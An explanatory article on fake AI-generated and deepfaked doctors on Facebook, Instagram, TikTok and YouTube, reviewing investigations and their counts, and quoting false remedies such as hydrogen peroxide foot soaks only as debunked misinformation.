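# Fake AI-generated doctors and health misinformation on Facebook and TikTok

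## What is a fake AI doctor, and how did such accounts appear?

A fake AI doctor is a figure in a video or picture that has been created or altered with artificial intelligence to make it seem that a medical professional is speaking. Since about 2023, reporters and researchers have found such figures on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, usually giving about a minute of health advice and often directing viewers to a product. Some use the face and voice of a real physician, while others are entirely invented.

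"Dr. John Valentine" is not a real person. He appears as a man in surgical scrubs on the account @healthylifesage, which had more than 1.3 million followers when Indicator, an investigative outlet, wrote about him in January 2026. In one Instagram video, the account's operators have him recommend soaking the feet in hydrogen peroxide, a household disinfectant, for ten minutes before bed. They promise viewers that this will reset the immune system by morning and clear chronic infections within a week. The video drew more than 275,000 likes.

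During a family argument about hydrogen peroxide, a relative sent the fake doctor's post to Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health and has a rare disease. Coffman texted back a duck emoji, for "quack". The relative insisted that nothing Coffman said was checking out, "and this is a doctor and you're not". That argument depended on the speaker being a doctor, which was false. Margot Burnell, president of the Canadian Medical Association, told Indicator that the peroxide claims were "misleading and disturbing".

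Valentine is an avatar, a computer-generated presenter that speaks a script somebody supplies. According to the Daily Dot's *AI-generated 'doctors' are scamming TikTok with fake credentials and bad advice*, a person making such a video in early 2025 downloaded an app, picked a face from a list of dozens, pasted in a few sentences and pressed a button. Indicator found more than two dozen accounts with synthetic doctors and other medical professionals, with a combined total of over 8.5 million followers or subscribers.

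### Invented doctors and impersonated doctors

An invented doctor, like Valentine, matches no real person. *AI doctors targeting Australians on Facebook* (Jackson, 2025) describes several Facebook pages for supposedly qualified professionals in Australian cities, none of whom existed. The security company ESET traced one "gynecologist" with a claimed 13 years of experience to an avatar app's stock library, available to any customer. These avatars come without a biography, so users can write one that suits the product. *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (Little, 2025) describes a woman selling hair oil on a TikTok account called Holistic Health Finds, who was presented at different times as a doctor, a former Victoria's Secret model and the wife of the best-paid plastic surgeon in Korea.

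An impersonated doctor is a real clinician or academic whose face or voice somebody has copied with AI to make them appear to say things they never said. An advertisement for moringa capsules used Dr. Karan Rajan's likeness and included a link to TikTok Shop, the platform's built-in marketplace. According to EBU Spotlight's *'Deepfake epidemic'*, the picture came from an early 2023 podcast in which Rajan discussed endometriosis. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes a similar copy of Professor Taylor-Robinson that talked about the menopause, a subject in which the real professor is not an expert.

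Such videos are deepfakes, meaning video or audio made or altered with AI in which a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Journalists and security firms often use the word for invented doctors too, but it fits them badly because there is no real clinician whose words were falsified.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their research review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They write that copying a clinician takes over existing authority, while inventing one creates an artificial source of expertise. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* proposes that viewers who recognise a physician's face, voice and posture extend their existing trust to the new claim before they have thought about it, and calls this "embodied authority transfer". The paper is conceptual, but the proposed mechanism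 fits scammers' practice of copying doctors people know from television.

A real doctor who is impersonated can complain, but nobody has the same personal stake in removing an invented doctor such as Dr. Valentine. Hilary Jones, a British television doctor, employs a specialist to find deepfakes of him and try to get them taken down, though he said in BMJ Group's *The BMJ investigates the rise of videos* that "they just pop up the next day under a different name". However, a suspicious viewer who looks up an invented doctor in a medical register should find nothing, while a search for an impersonated doctor may well lead to a licensed physician and falsely reassure the viewer.

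The two types can overlap. In *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products on TikTok*, Little (2023) examined TikTok Shop videos for the watchdog Media Matters for America. Merchants had apparently laid new faces over footage of real doctors. Some of the figures still wore scrubs embroidered with the real doctors' names. One, based on the podiatrist Dana Brems, seemed to have the face of the singer Selena Gomez.

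One case falls outside both types. A network of accounts called Vitality Sphere gained millions of followers with AI-made health cartoons, including one in which a stalk of broccoli shadowboxes while a narrator praises it as the best vegetable against cancer. Such videos are typical of AI slop, which is cheap, repetitive AI-generated content made in bulk to attract views. The accounts and a line of books carried the name "Dr. Kim Bado", presented as a surgeon and health expert. Indicator's *A real doctor used a pseudonym to post viral health AI slop*, a joint report with the German broadcaster NDR, identified Bado as Dr. Hakim Bahdo, a real doctor who heads the obstetrics and gynaecology department of a hospital in Saarland. The description of one book, "Reverse Type 2 Diabetes Naturally", promised a "doctor-approved roadmap", which was narrowly true. One expert thought Bahdo's online activity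 pushed the limits of the German professional code for doctors. Because he was not a fake AI doctor, the accounts would have passed a check for whether a physician was behind them.

### AI, credentials and advice

Dr. Valentine's peroxide video was made with AI, relied on credentials that nobody held, and gave wrong advice. Each of these faults can occur without the other two.

In the summer of 2025 Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, built an avatar of a plastic surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Florida from photographs and a 15-second voice recording. Thirty of the surgeon's own patients asked it about recovery after an operation, including pain and drains. Software matched each question to one of ten topics and played an answer that the surgical team had recorded and checked in advance. The avatar answered 297 of 300 questions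 suitably. The Rajan advertisement used roughly the same technique, but here the clinicians controlled every word and the researchers told patients beforehand that they were talking to an AI replica, so there was no false credential and no bad advice. All thirty patients found the avatar trustworthy, though they already knew the surgeon and were each paid $100, so the result doesn't show how strangers would react. Pierce notes in *New AMA Guidelines Counter AI Deepfakes Impersonating Physicians* that American Medical Association policy also accepts some AI-made media as useful for education and patient engagement.

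On social media, the closest thing to that warning is an AI label, a notice on a post that AI made or altered it. Either the uploader or the platform can add one. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI tool puts in its output so that software can recognise it later. Neither one shows whether the advice is sound.

False medical credentials are older than AI-generated doctors. Little recalls in her 2025 article that in 2021, TikTok accounts selling weight-loss supplements used stock photographs of doctors to look legitimate, or reused one clip of a doctor nodding and smiling. Those sellers had also altered the before-and-after videos, so the deception wasn't limited to credentials, as it would be if an actor in a white coat told viewers to wear sunscreen.

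People who don't claim to be doctors also give plenty of bad health advice. Joffe-Block (2025), in *Bad wellness advice is all over social media*, profiled Mallory DeMille, who makes videos about the unproven remedies and sales tactics of wellness influencers, some of whom had used the Los Angeles wildfires to attract attention. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) notes that influencers seem familiar and sincere while AI doctors seem qualified, but that these impressions have no bearing on whether a claim is accurate.

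Health misinformation is a health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, whatever the speaker intended and whether or not AI was involved. Coffman's relative, who passed on the peroxide video in good faith, was still spreading misinformation. Disinformation is narrower and covers only falsehoods that someone makes or shares to deceive. Baydili and colleagues also distinguish unconfirmed claims from those that evidence has shown to be false, and many of these videos fall between the two. DW's *Fact check* (2023) looked at an AI doctor on Facebook who said chia seeds "can help get diabetes under control", and rated the claim false. The diabetologist DW consulted objected that there was no evidence of a cure or of complete control, but the quoted claim was weaker than that, and studies had found some benefit from chia seeds in people with type 2 diabetes.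 "Misleading" might have been the better verdict, though the claim could still be dangerous if a viewer with diabetes acted on it.

That last step, harm to a patient, is also separate. Baydili and colleagues treat a video's spread, its credibility, any change in behaviour and any clinical damage as distinct outcomes, and evidence for one does not establish the next. Coffman's relative believed Dr. Valentine, but that alone does not show that the relative was harmed.

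### What the videos sell, and who is watching

The product is usually a dietary supplement, which is a pill, powder or drink that a company markets as an addition to the diet. In the United States, the seller does not need approval for a supplement's effectiveness before putting it on the market. But the law does not allow disease claims, which are statements that a supplement treats, cures or prevents a disease. A fake doctor is useful because he can make claims on video that may not appear on the bottle. In one of ESET's examples, the "doctor" praised a natural extract as better than the weight-loss drug Ozempic, but the link led to an Amazon page for "relaxation drops".

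Such links are often affiliate links. In affiliate marketing, a seller pays outsiders a commission for each sale made through their link, which carries a code identifying whom to pay. The person who makes the video therefore need not work for the company whose capsules it advertises. This arrangement is ordinary in online retail, but it is also used in some seriously misleading health advertising. The Social Science Research Council's *Clickbait Cures* summarises an investigation of affiliate programmes in the European Union that began with 390 products advertised on Facebook and Google with unfounded claims, such as that they could cure diabetes or psoriasis.

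Fake AI doctors have a large potential audience. *Moms, Coaches, Doctors, Entrepreneurs*, a Pew Research Center study by Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues (2026), reports that 40% of US adults get health and wellness information from social media influencers or podcasts. The share is half among adults under 50 and 19% among those 65 and over. Pew asked whether people *ever* do this, so the figures include occasional users, and it did not ask about AI. Only one in ten of these users trust all or most of the information, and about two-thirds trust some of it.

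Two-thirds of the users mostly come across this material by chance, so they meet the speaker before they know anything about them. Stocking and colleagues examined the profiles of 6,828 influencers with large followings and found that 41% described themselves as some kind of health professional, a category that includes chiropractors, nutritionists and massage therapists; 17% claimed a background in conventional medicine, as doctors, dentists or nurses. Someone in scrubs giving advice is therefore not unusual. Only 19% of the influencers had Facebook accounts, but the sample was limited to people with at least 100,000 followers on YouTube, Instagram or TikTok, or a top-ranked podcast. It left out pages that exist only on Facebook, and investigators have since found many fake doctors there.

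### How the accounts appeared

The dates below are those of the reports. The accounts themselves were often older.

- August 2023: Little described TikTok Shop merchants using deepfake doctors to endorse fat-burning cream and teeth whitener, in videos with well over 10 million views.
- October 2023: DW examined invented doctors on Facebook and Instagram, many of them speaking Hindi.
- July 2024: The BMJ reported that scammers were copying well-known British television doctors, among them Hilary Jones and Michael Mosley.
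- August 2024: Bitdefender's *Deep Dive on Supplement Scams* (2024), research by a company that sells security software, counted over 1,000 deepfake videos in health scams that spring, with film stars and footballers among the faces as well as doctors.
- March 2025: Rolling Stone covered AI doctors selling unproven supplements, as Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) recounts.
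- August 2025: CBS News took up the impersonation of doctors in *How AI doctors are flooding the internet with false health advice*.
- January 2026: Indicator published its report on Dr. Valentine and the other synthetic doctors.
- February 2026: Science Feedback found 18 more accounts on TikTok in a few hours of searching.
- Spring 2026: The American Medical Association asked federal and state lawmakers to act, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026).
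- July 2026: The New York Times and the marketing agency Hallam brought the subject to a much wider public.
- August and September 2026: Sumter, in *This is Medical Advice*, described a network of 150 YouTube channels aimed at older people, and Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) listed 232 Facebook accounts.

The growing number of reports is weak evidence that fake AI doctors are becoming more common, because reporters find more once they know what to look for. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told AFP in 2024 that doctor deepfakes "really took off this year", but this was his judgement rather than a count.

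The change in the fake doctors is easier to document. Little's deepfake doctors of 2023 did not speak. They nodded at the product from one half of a split screen, with flickering around the edges of their faces. The ones DW found that autumn could talk, but only the mouth moved, and Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, thought they were easy to recognise as fakes. Gilbert worried about the next step, an AI doctor that would answer people in real time. Less than two years later, the Mayo Clinic's avatar was doing a limited and carefully supervised version of that.

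## What did the reports of July 2026 find?

In July 2026 The New York Times published an investigation describing the content of supplement advertisements with AI-generated presenters. The same month, Hallam, a digital marketing agency in the UK, published a count of TikTok videos that showed signs of AI. Its results include the widely repeated figure that 40% of top health videos showed these signs. Hallam did not count fake doctors, although the 40% figure is easily mistaken for such a count.

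### What the Times found in the advertisements

The Times released its video report, *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*, on 21 July, after its reporters had reviewed hundreds of advertisements. According to *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026), the presenters were avatars made to look like physicians or practitioners of traditional Eastern medicine, with fake credentials displayed in fake offices. *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (Harry, 2026), a summary in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, adds that all of the figures were fictional.

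Many of the advertisements showed American flags or suburban settings, apparently to make the speaker seem familiar and trustworthy. Some of the people who make such videos work abroad. One Chinese marketing firm with 40 employees told the Times that it produced about 1,200 AI videos a day for the American market, at around $10 each. The firm also advertised toys and electronics, so that figure covers more than health videos or fake doctors.

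EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* points out that supplement advertising often relies on vague phrases such as "supports immune health". Many advertisers in the Times investigation went much further. One claimed that a herbal supplement treated kidney disease better than medication. A patient who believed this disease claim would have a reason to stop taking a prescribed drug. Harry reports that some advertisers backed such comparisons with fake research data. The Times noted that these advertisements would be illegal on American television. They face little enforcement online, and many of the brands belong to anonymous companies.

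The advertisers seemed to be targeting older women, or in Harry's wording, middle-aged and older women in the United States. This does not show who saw the advertisements or bought anything.

Accounts of the Times investigation differ on what it found hundreds of. Ayala (2026), in *Spot the Difference*, writes that it uncovered hundreds of AI-generated wellness influencers, while McEvoy, Harry and EMARKETER all refer to hundreds of advertisements. These counts are not interchangeable because a seller can use one avatar in dozens of advertisements. The reporters also focused on AI-made advertising, so their collection cannot show how much supplement advertising uses fake doctors. It does show that the practice was common enough for reporters to find hundreds of examples, and that advertisers were repeating a formula.

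TikTok told the Times that it removes advertisements with false health claims and bans the accounts responsible. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that it labels AI-generated content. Meta's answer doesn't address the medical claims, since an advertisement with a correct AI label can still claim that a herb works better than a patient's kidney medicine. Several of the advertisements that the Times sent to the companies stayed online until the reporters asked about them.

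### The buyer in the Times report

The Times also interviewed a customer, Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old retired truck driver. She has an autoimmune condition and had long lived with joint pain, inflammation and fatigue. After seeing Facebook advertisements about the health effects of moringa, a plant sold as powder and capsules, she ordered a product from the brand Rosabella. She had taken it for months when she learned of a recall over salmonella, which US health agencies had linked to several illnesses.

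Wundrow said her health got worse while she was taking the capsules, and she wondered whether they were the cause. She did not catch salmonella, and symptoms of autoimmune disease can worsen for many reasons, so her experience alone cannot show whether the capsules made her worse. The contamination was a fault in the product, so it would have been just as dangerous to someone who bought the capsules after seeing an honest advertisement.

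Wundrow's case is weaker evidence about fake doctors than its place in the investigation might suggest. McEvoy and Harry describe advertisements that praised moringa, and EMARKETER mentions a misleading endorsement, but neither account identifies the speaker as a fake doctor. The case shows that a sick person will buy a supplement because of health claims on Facebook, but it is unclear whether she bought it because someone appeared to be a doctor.

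Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, did not respond to the Times. A competitor is suing the company over AI-generated "doctors" in TikTok videos for Rosabella, according to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*. Ambrosia has argued in court that the competitor has not plausibly tied the company to what outside video makers did.

### The supplement industry's reply

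The Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN), a trade association for the supplement industry, responded within about a week. It said that fake experts and illegal disease claims "are not features of the dietary supplement industry" and are "clear violations of the law". According to Chain Drug Review's *CRN calls for crackdown on AI supplement ads*, CRN said that AI had not created deceptive supplement marketing but had made it quicker to produce and easier to spread. It argued that this marketing also hurts manufacturers that pay for research and quality control, because they have to compete with sellers who don't. It asked for stronger enforcement against those sellers and renewed its support for a mandatory federal register of supplements.

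CRN is right about the history, as the stock-photo doctors of 2021 show. It may also be right that anonymous online brands have little to do with the established manufacturers it represents.

CRN's claim about the industry as a whole is harder to assess, because illegal practices can still be common and nobody in this exchange had a figure for the share of supplement sellers who use fake doctors. Ordinary supplement promotion also has problems. McEvoy summarises an analysis by Ricke and Seifert of 105 products that German influencers promoted on Instagram. None of the influencers mentioned drug interactions or warned about overdoses, and the researchers judged that just over half of the product names suggested exaggerated or false effects. The study covered only public posts by German influencers, so it provides little evidence about CRN's members. Still, its findings make it difficult to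 blame all misleading promotion on a few criminals using avatar software.

### Twenty-five doctors on Instagram

The Times looked at advertisements, so everything it found was selling something. *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram*, published by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es on 27 July 2026, instead examined 25 Instagram accounts whose AI-generated presenters claimed to be doctors. Sixteen of them (64%) sold products through their profiles, mostly food supplements but also advice books and a serum for baldness.

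The other nine did not sell products in this way. In February, Science Feedback had also found several fake doctors on TikTok with no obvious commercial activity. An account may build an audience first and sell to it later.

The most popular video that Maldita.es describes had more than 49 million views, about an eighth of the 397 million for all 25 accounts. In it, a "doctor" named Huang falsely claims that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice can dissolve kidney stones in three days. When the accounts sold supplements, the "doctors" promised similar benefits, but the Amazon pages for almost all of the products carried a notice that health authorities had not evaluated them and that they were not meant to treat or cure any disease.

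The operators could also easily replace these doctors. The account that became "Dr. Marlon Campbell" began with videos of a lemon in a white coat, then switched to a doctor with Asian features, and later to an African American one. Its name changed three times between January and July. Eleven of the 25 accounts had changed names at least once. Three had Meta's blue badge, which is supposed to mean that the company has verified the user's identity. Meta later told Maldita.es that it was investigating the accounts and had acted against some of them.

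Maldita.es selected these accounts because they featured fake doctors, so its work cannot show how often an ordinary user would come across one. Hallam's study comes closer to answering that, because it began with searches that anyone might make.

### How Hallam reached 40%

Hallam's staff opened a new TikTok account, so that no viewing history would influence the results, and ran 25 searches on health, money, education, careers and public information. They used Zeeschuimer, a tool that records the posts a social media site displays, to collect the top 50 or so results for each search, 1,198 videos in total. They reviewed each video by hand for signs that it was made with AI, such as a synthetic voice, visual artefacts, a repetitive script, a certain style of caption or AI-generated music.

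They found such signs in 235 videos, or 19.6%. Among the categories Hallam broke down, health had the highest rate, ahead of education at 25% and money at 15%. Hallam reported that 42 of the first 50 videos for "health tips" had these signs. The other counts below are calculated from its percentages, based on 50 videos per search.

| TikTok search | Share with signs of AI | Number of videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
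| "health tips" | 84% | 42 of 50 |
| "fitness" | 44% | 22 of 50 |
| "doctor advice" | 28% | 14 of 50 |
| "nutrition tips" | 24% | 12 of 50 |
| "mental health tips" | 18% | 9 of 50 |
| All five | 39.6% | 99 of 250 |

The 40% figure represents 99 of 250 health videos, and 42 of those 99 came from one search, "health tips". Without that search, the figure falls to 57 of 200, or 28.5%. That is still about twice the rate in the rest of the study, where 136 of 948 videos (14.3%) showed signs of AI. Health does seem to attract more of this material, but the size of the gap depends heavily on that one search.

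It is unclear why "health tips" was so different. The word "tips" can't explain it, because the searches for nutrition tips and mental health tips had the lowest rates in the category. Perhaps people who make videos in bulk aim them at the broadest phrase. If so, someone who searched for a particular illness might see much less AI, but Hallam did not report any searches of that kind.

### What the 40% does not measure

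Hallam counted 99 videos that showed signs of AI, but did not publish how many had presenters who claimed to be medical professionals. The criterion would cover a cartoon with a synthetic voice, or a real physician's video with AI-generated background music, so the 99 videos do not necessarily include any fake doctors. For "doctor advice", the search closest to the subject, the number of fake doctors could be anywhere from zero to 14.

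Hallam also did not check whether the advice was accurate, so its reviewers would have flagged the Mayo Clinic's supervised surgeon avatar as AI but not a real person recommending peroxide foot baths. Dan McCartney, the agency's head of search and social, compared the 84% AI share for "health tips" with earlier research that found misinformation in 52% of top TikTok mental health tips. But "mental health tips" had the lowest AI share of the five health searches, at 18%. If the 52% and 18% applied to the same videos, about two thirds of the misleading ones would have shown no sign of AI, even if every AI video was misleading.

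The sample is also much narrower than "health videos on TikTok", since it consists of the top results of five searches by one new account. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* described the 40% as a share of "the most-viewed health videos", but Hallam took the top search results and did not rank them by views. The Pew survey found that many people never search for health advice but come across it by chance.

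The search for "doctor advice" also covered only 50 videos. Even if they were a random sample from a larger pool, 14 out of 50 would be compatible with a true share of about 17% to 42%. They were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

### Could the reviewers tell?

Hallam gives no error rate for its manual review. It does not report whether two people judged each video independently, how often they agreed, or how accurately they classified videos of known origin. Some of the signs the reviewers used are ambiguous, because people wrote repetitive scripts and copied one another's caption styles long before they had AI.

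If the reviewers caught every AI video but also mistakenly flagged one human-made video in ten, the true overall share would be about 11% instead of the 19.6% Hallam reported. The share for "doctor advice" would be 20% instead of 28%. The share for "health tips" would fall only from 84% to 82%, because that search returned so few human-made videos to misjudge. The reviewers may also have missed some AI videos. If they missed one in five and made no other errors, the true overall share would be 24.5%. The 84% is therefore much more reliable than Hallam's lower figures, at least as a description of what its account saw.

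TikTok's labels would not have helped much in checking whether a video was AI-made. When Indicator posted AI-made images and videos on five platforms as a test, TikTok labelled the content made with its own AI tool but none of the other AI videos.

Estimates of how much TikTok content is AI-generated depend on the definition used. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, reviewed videos under popular tags by hand, using data from May 2026. It classed only 1.6% of fitness videos as AI slop, according to the trade site Net Influencer, while Hallam found signs of AI in 44% of its fitness results. Both could be right, because Kapwing was counting low-quality AI content made to farm views or attention, according to WeRSM, a site that covers social media. A video of a real workout with AI music might well count for Hallam, but probably not for Kapwing.

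The results also depended heavily on where the researchers looked. Kapwing, using the same definition as in its fitness count, reported in *The TikTok AI Slop Report* that 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) TikTok recommended to a brand-new account were slop. Hallam also used a brand-new account, and people with a long viewing history may see quite different results.

### Fewer likes, more shares

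Hallam singled out sharing as the clearest warning sign in its engagement data. The AI videos averaged fewer likes than the others (44,500 against 69,400) and fewer comments (496 against 791), but about 9% more shares (7,856 against 7,221).

The difference in sharing is greater relative to likes, with roughly 18 shares for every 100 likes on the AI videos and about 10 on the others. Perhaps viewers enjoyed the AI videos less but thought someone they knew could use the information. Coffman's relative similarly shared Dr. Valentine's peroxide video, though to win an argument.

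The AI videos may have collected extra shares because of their subject. These averages cover all 25 searches, and the AI videos were concentrated in health, especially "health tips", which people may tend to share whoever makes them. A comparison within each search would help to settle this, but Hallam published only the overall averages. It also gave no medians, and with 235 AI videos, a few that went viral could account for the whole 9%.

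Hallam also wrote that AI content was "spreading faster", but it measured total shares at only one point in time, so its data cannot show how quickly the content spread.

### Warnings from doctors and TikTok's objection

Press coverage of the study gave examples of the fake doctors. The Next Web describes one who promoted "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max", a supplement said to fix hair, nails and joints. Hallam found no trace of the product online. It may never have existed, or the name in the video may have been a garbled version of something else. Other clips recommended a spoonful of Coca-Cola with onion for pain, or repeated old cancer myths about deodorant, sleeping near a phone and microwaving food in plastic. The Next Web also reports that the top AI videos averaged 2.5 million views, but it does not say how many videos that average covers.

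Emma Runswick, deputy chair of the British Medical Association's council, responded that platforms such as TikTok had to do more against "dangerous fake medical advice". Alex Ruani, who researches health misinformation at University College London, called the videos "industrialised exploitation of trust". Frankie Swords, England's National Medical Director since 1 June according to her official biography, *Professor Frankie Swords*, said that many clinicians were seeing more patients who felt "worried and confused due to false advice". Her statement is useful because Hallam had no data from clinics, but it summarises what clinicians have told her and gives no numbers. The Next Web also quotes her only on false advice in general, which patients could have got from a human influencer or a relative.

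In February, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that scammers were copying the faces and voices of real physicians. He said that one doctor's mother had believed a fake video of her daughter. Hallam's figures measure the share of AI in search results and don't show how common this kind of impersonation is.

TikTok rejected the study, saying that the agency behind it had "commercial interests" and that the results misrepresented the platform. It added that it removes harmful health misinformation and works with the World Health Organization and the NHS.

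Hallam has a commercial interest in the subject, because an agency with a search and social media team benefits when companies worry about AI content. Its study includes a section on why regulated brands should pay attention, followed by advice on how they should handle such content. This interest may also have affected how Hallam presented its findings. It announced that one in five top TikTok videos "are now AI generated", but its reviewers had found signs of AI generation *or assistance* in one in five results from 25 chosen searches.

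A commercial motive seems much less likely to explain the count of 42 videos out of 50, because the reviewers would have had to be wrong about most of them. Anyone with a new account could repeat the search, though the results will have changed since. The basic method is respectable, and researchers without clients also use it. In June 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, judged the top 30 search results by hand for 13 hashtags, including #health, on TikTok and Instagram. Groups with no marketing services to sell had also already found fake doctors on TikTok. One video from the accounts that Science Feedback identified in February had reached 14 million views.

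TikTok has a better case on the second half of its objection. Hallam's percentages don't accurately reflect TikTok as a whole, since they come from a small number of searches that the agency picked for their importance. However, a person who types "health tips" into the app sees only the results of that search. TikTok has its own commercial interest in how this looks and far better data than any outside researcher, but it offered no alternative figure in the reply that The Next Web quotes.

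## How many such accounts are there, and how many people do they reach?

By December 2026, investigators had found more than a thousand accounts with fake AI doctors, most of them on YouTube. Nobody outside the platforms knows the total number, or how many people have watched the videos. The largest published following is 81.5 million on Facebook, but that figure covers a wider collection of AI characters, most of whom are not doctors.

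### The 232 accounts on Facebook

Maldita.es put that collection together in September 2026, listing 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish that were posting AI slop about health. The characters included grandparents and healers as well as doctors. The Spanish version of the investigation, Maldita.es' *De médicos a curanderos* (2026), has the same headline totals.

Of the 232 accounts, 84 (36.2%) had published videos in which AI characters posed as doctors. Only 37 accounts (16%) presented themselves as doctors, often with "doctor", "Dr" or "Dra" in the name or a claim in the profile to be a health professional. One of the 37 was apparently called Grandma May, so a white coat or a stethoscope may have been enough for an account to be counted. Another had "Dra Barbara" as its account name and "Dr K. Smith" on its profile picture.

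If all 37 are among the 84, the other 47 accounts showed a fake AI doctor at some point but weren't built around one. The better figure for how many accounts used fake doctors at all is 84, and 37 is better for how many depended on them. The figure of 81.5 million followers is the total for all 232 accounts, including those that showed no doctor.

All 29 of the Spanish-language doctor accounts had published misinformation about some illness, and 12 of them (41%) had made unsupported claims about cancer. Two of these "doctors" said that coffee can "stop cancer", and others credited turmeric or soursop. A "Dr Alejandro Gómez" named four fruits that supposedly starve cancer cells, and asked viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. Many did, and one thanked the doctor for his advice. The 41% is a share of accounts, not of posts, and is based on only 29 accounts in one language.

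### Instagram, where most of the characters are not doctors

In July, Maldita.es had done a similar exercise on Instagram. *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026) covers 250 AI-generated profiles with a combined 53.7 million followers. The reporters sorted them by character: 94 "holistic" experts, 82 figures with "ancestral wisdom" such as monks and African grandmothers, 61 wise old country people, and 13 religious figures, including a 99-year-old Amish woman. Across these groups, 25 accounts posed as doctors or could easily pass for them, including those of "Dr. Huang" and "Dr. Marlon Campbell".

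Those 25 accounts had 3.6 million followers. Doctors made up 10% of the accounts but had only about 7% of the followers, averaging about 144,000 each compared with about 223,000 for the other characters. The psychologist Natalia Martín told the reporters that people who distrust conventional medicine may find a wise grandparent more convincing than a health professional. Because average followings differ between types of character, taking 16% of 81.5 million may not give a good estimate of the following of Facebook's fake doctors.

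It was not always clear who counted as a doctor, and a count based on what the operators claim will miss some characters whom viewers take for doctors. "Felipe Nutrition" does not have the title in his name, but his profile begins with "Cardiology" and he takes patients' blood pressure. In a video with 3.1 million views, he says that a drink of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric can save people from spending thousands of dollars on insulin or metformin, a diabetes drug. "Emilio Vega" calls himself only a content creator specialising in natural medicine, but one person commented "thank you, doctor" on his video about pouring coconut oil and hydrogen peroxide into an ear, which had more than 6.5 million views.

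Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its "verified" blue check to AI-generated "doctors" and "healers"* (2026) covers a different set of 25 Instagram accounts, which together had more than five million followers and 389 million views. All of them had Meta's verification badge, compared with only three of the 25 self-styled doctors in the other set. Many of the characters were healers, such as Baba Matryona, supposedly from a Siberian village, who offered a cure for high blood pressure.

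### YouTube and the advertisements

On YouTube, almost all the characters are doctors. Maldita.es's *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) lists 1,046 channels with a combined 23.7 million subscribers and almost 1.84 billion views. (The methodology note gives more than 1.8 billion subscribers, evidently meaning views.) The operators had posted more than 96,400 videos in 33 languages, most often Spanish, English and Portuguese.

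The average channel had about 23,000 subscribers, while the average account in the Facebook investigation had about 350,000 followers. The accounts in the investigation that found the most therefore had a much smaller following than the 232 on Facebook, and the total of 81.5 million followers excludes the platform where most of the known fake doctors are.

Two smaller counts from early 2026 also focused on medical characters. Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* covered five platforms, and its best-known example was Dr. Valentine. Science Feedback looked only at TikTok. The characters on TikTok included copies of the weight-loss doctor Garth Davis and of Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopaedic surgeons who co-host a podcast.

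The newest count, from 1 December, covers advertisements. Silverman's *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (2026) describes how Indicator and six partner newsrooms traced a large advertising network to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company behind diet and health apps. They found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts, and more than 90 Facebook pages that featured fake doctors, scientists and influencers. The partners analysed over 30,000 advertisements, which Meta had shown more than 400 million times in the European Union in the year to June 2026. Maldita.es' *Médicos falsos, apps de "bienestar" y un negocio millonario* (2026) reports that more than 22,600 advertisements were aimed at Spain.

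Not all of these doctors were made with AI. According to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* (2026), more than 3,000 of the advertisements quoted an endocrinologist called "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", using at least 40 different photographs. Many of the photographs were AI-generated, stock images or impossible to verify. Another advertisement named a gynaecologist who does not exist, but its only picture was a pencil drawing of a stomach. The 400 million is the number of times Meta showed the network's advertisements, so the number of times someone saw a fake AI doctor must be lower.

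| Who and when | Platform | How they found the accounts | Number | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator, January 2026 | Five platforms | Reporters' own research | Over two dozen, all medical characters | Over 8.5 million followers |
| Science Feedback, February 2026 | TikTok | Search for "doctor advice", then TikTok's suggested accounts | 18, all posting AI doctors | Several hundred thousand followers each, in most cases |
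| Maldita.es, July 2026 | Instagram | Reporters' feeds, then the followers of the first accounts | 250, including 25 doctors | 53.7 million followers; 3.6 million for the doctors |
| Maldita.es, July 2026 | Instagram | Profiles with Meta's verification badge | 25 doctors and healers | Over 5 million followers, 389 million views |
| Maldita.es, July 2026 | YouTube | Scraping tool, one file per language | 1,046, nearly all doctors | 23.7 million subscribers, 1.84 billion views |
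| Maldita.es, September 2026 | Facebook | Reporters' own research in English and Spanish | 232, including 37 doctors | 81.5 million followers for all 232 |
| Silverman, December 2026 | Advertisements on Meta's platforms | Advertisements, websites and company records | Over 90 pages, over 70 fake experts | Shown over 400 million times in the EU |

### What followers and views measure

Adding these rows together would count some accounts more than once, because they appear in more than one investigation. The 150 YouTube channels that Sumter followed may well overlap with the 1,046. Operators also use several platforms. The TikTok account @wellnesstips66, which used an AI copy of Zalzal, had counterparts on Facebook and YouTube, which Science Feedback found by searching for the same picture and username.

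Even within one row, a follower total counts a person once for every account they follow. One of the Instagram profiles, the monk Yan Chen, had more than 1.3 million followers. If every follower were a real person, the 250 profiles would have reached at least 1.3 million different people (if Chen's followers included everyone else's) and at most 53.7 million (if nobody followed more than one profile). The real number is probably well below the maximum, because someone who enjoys one monk's remedies is likely to follow other monks too.

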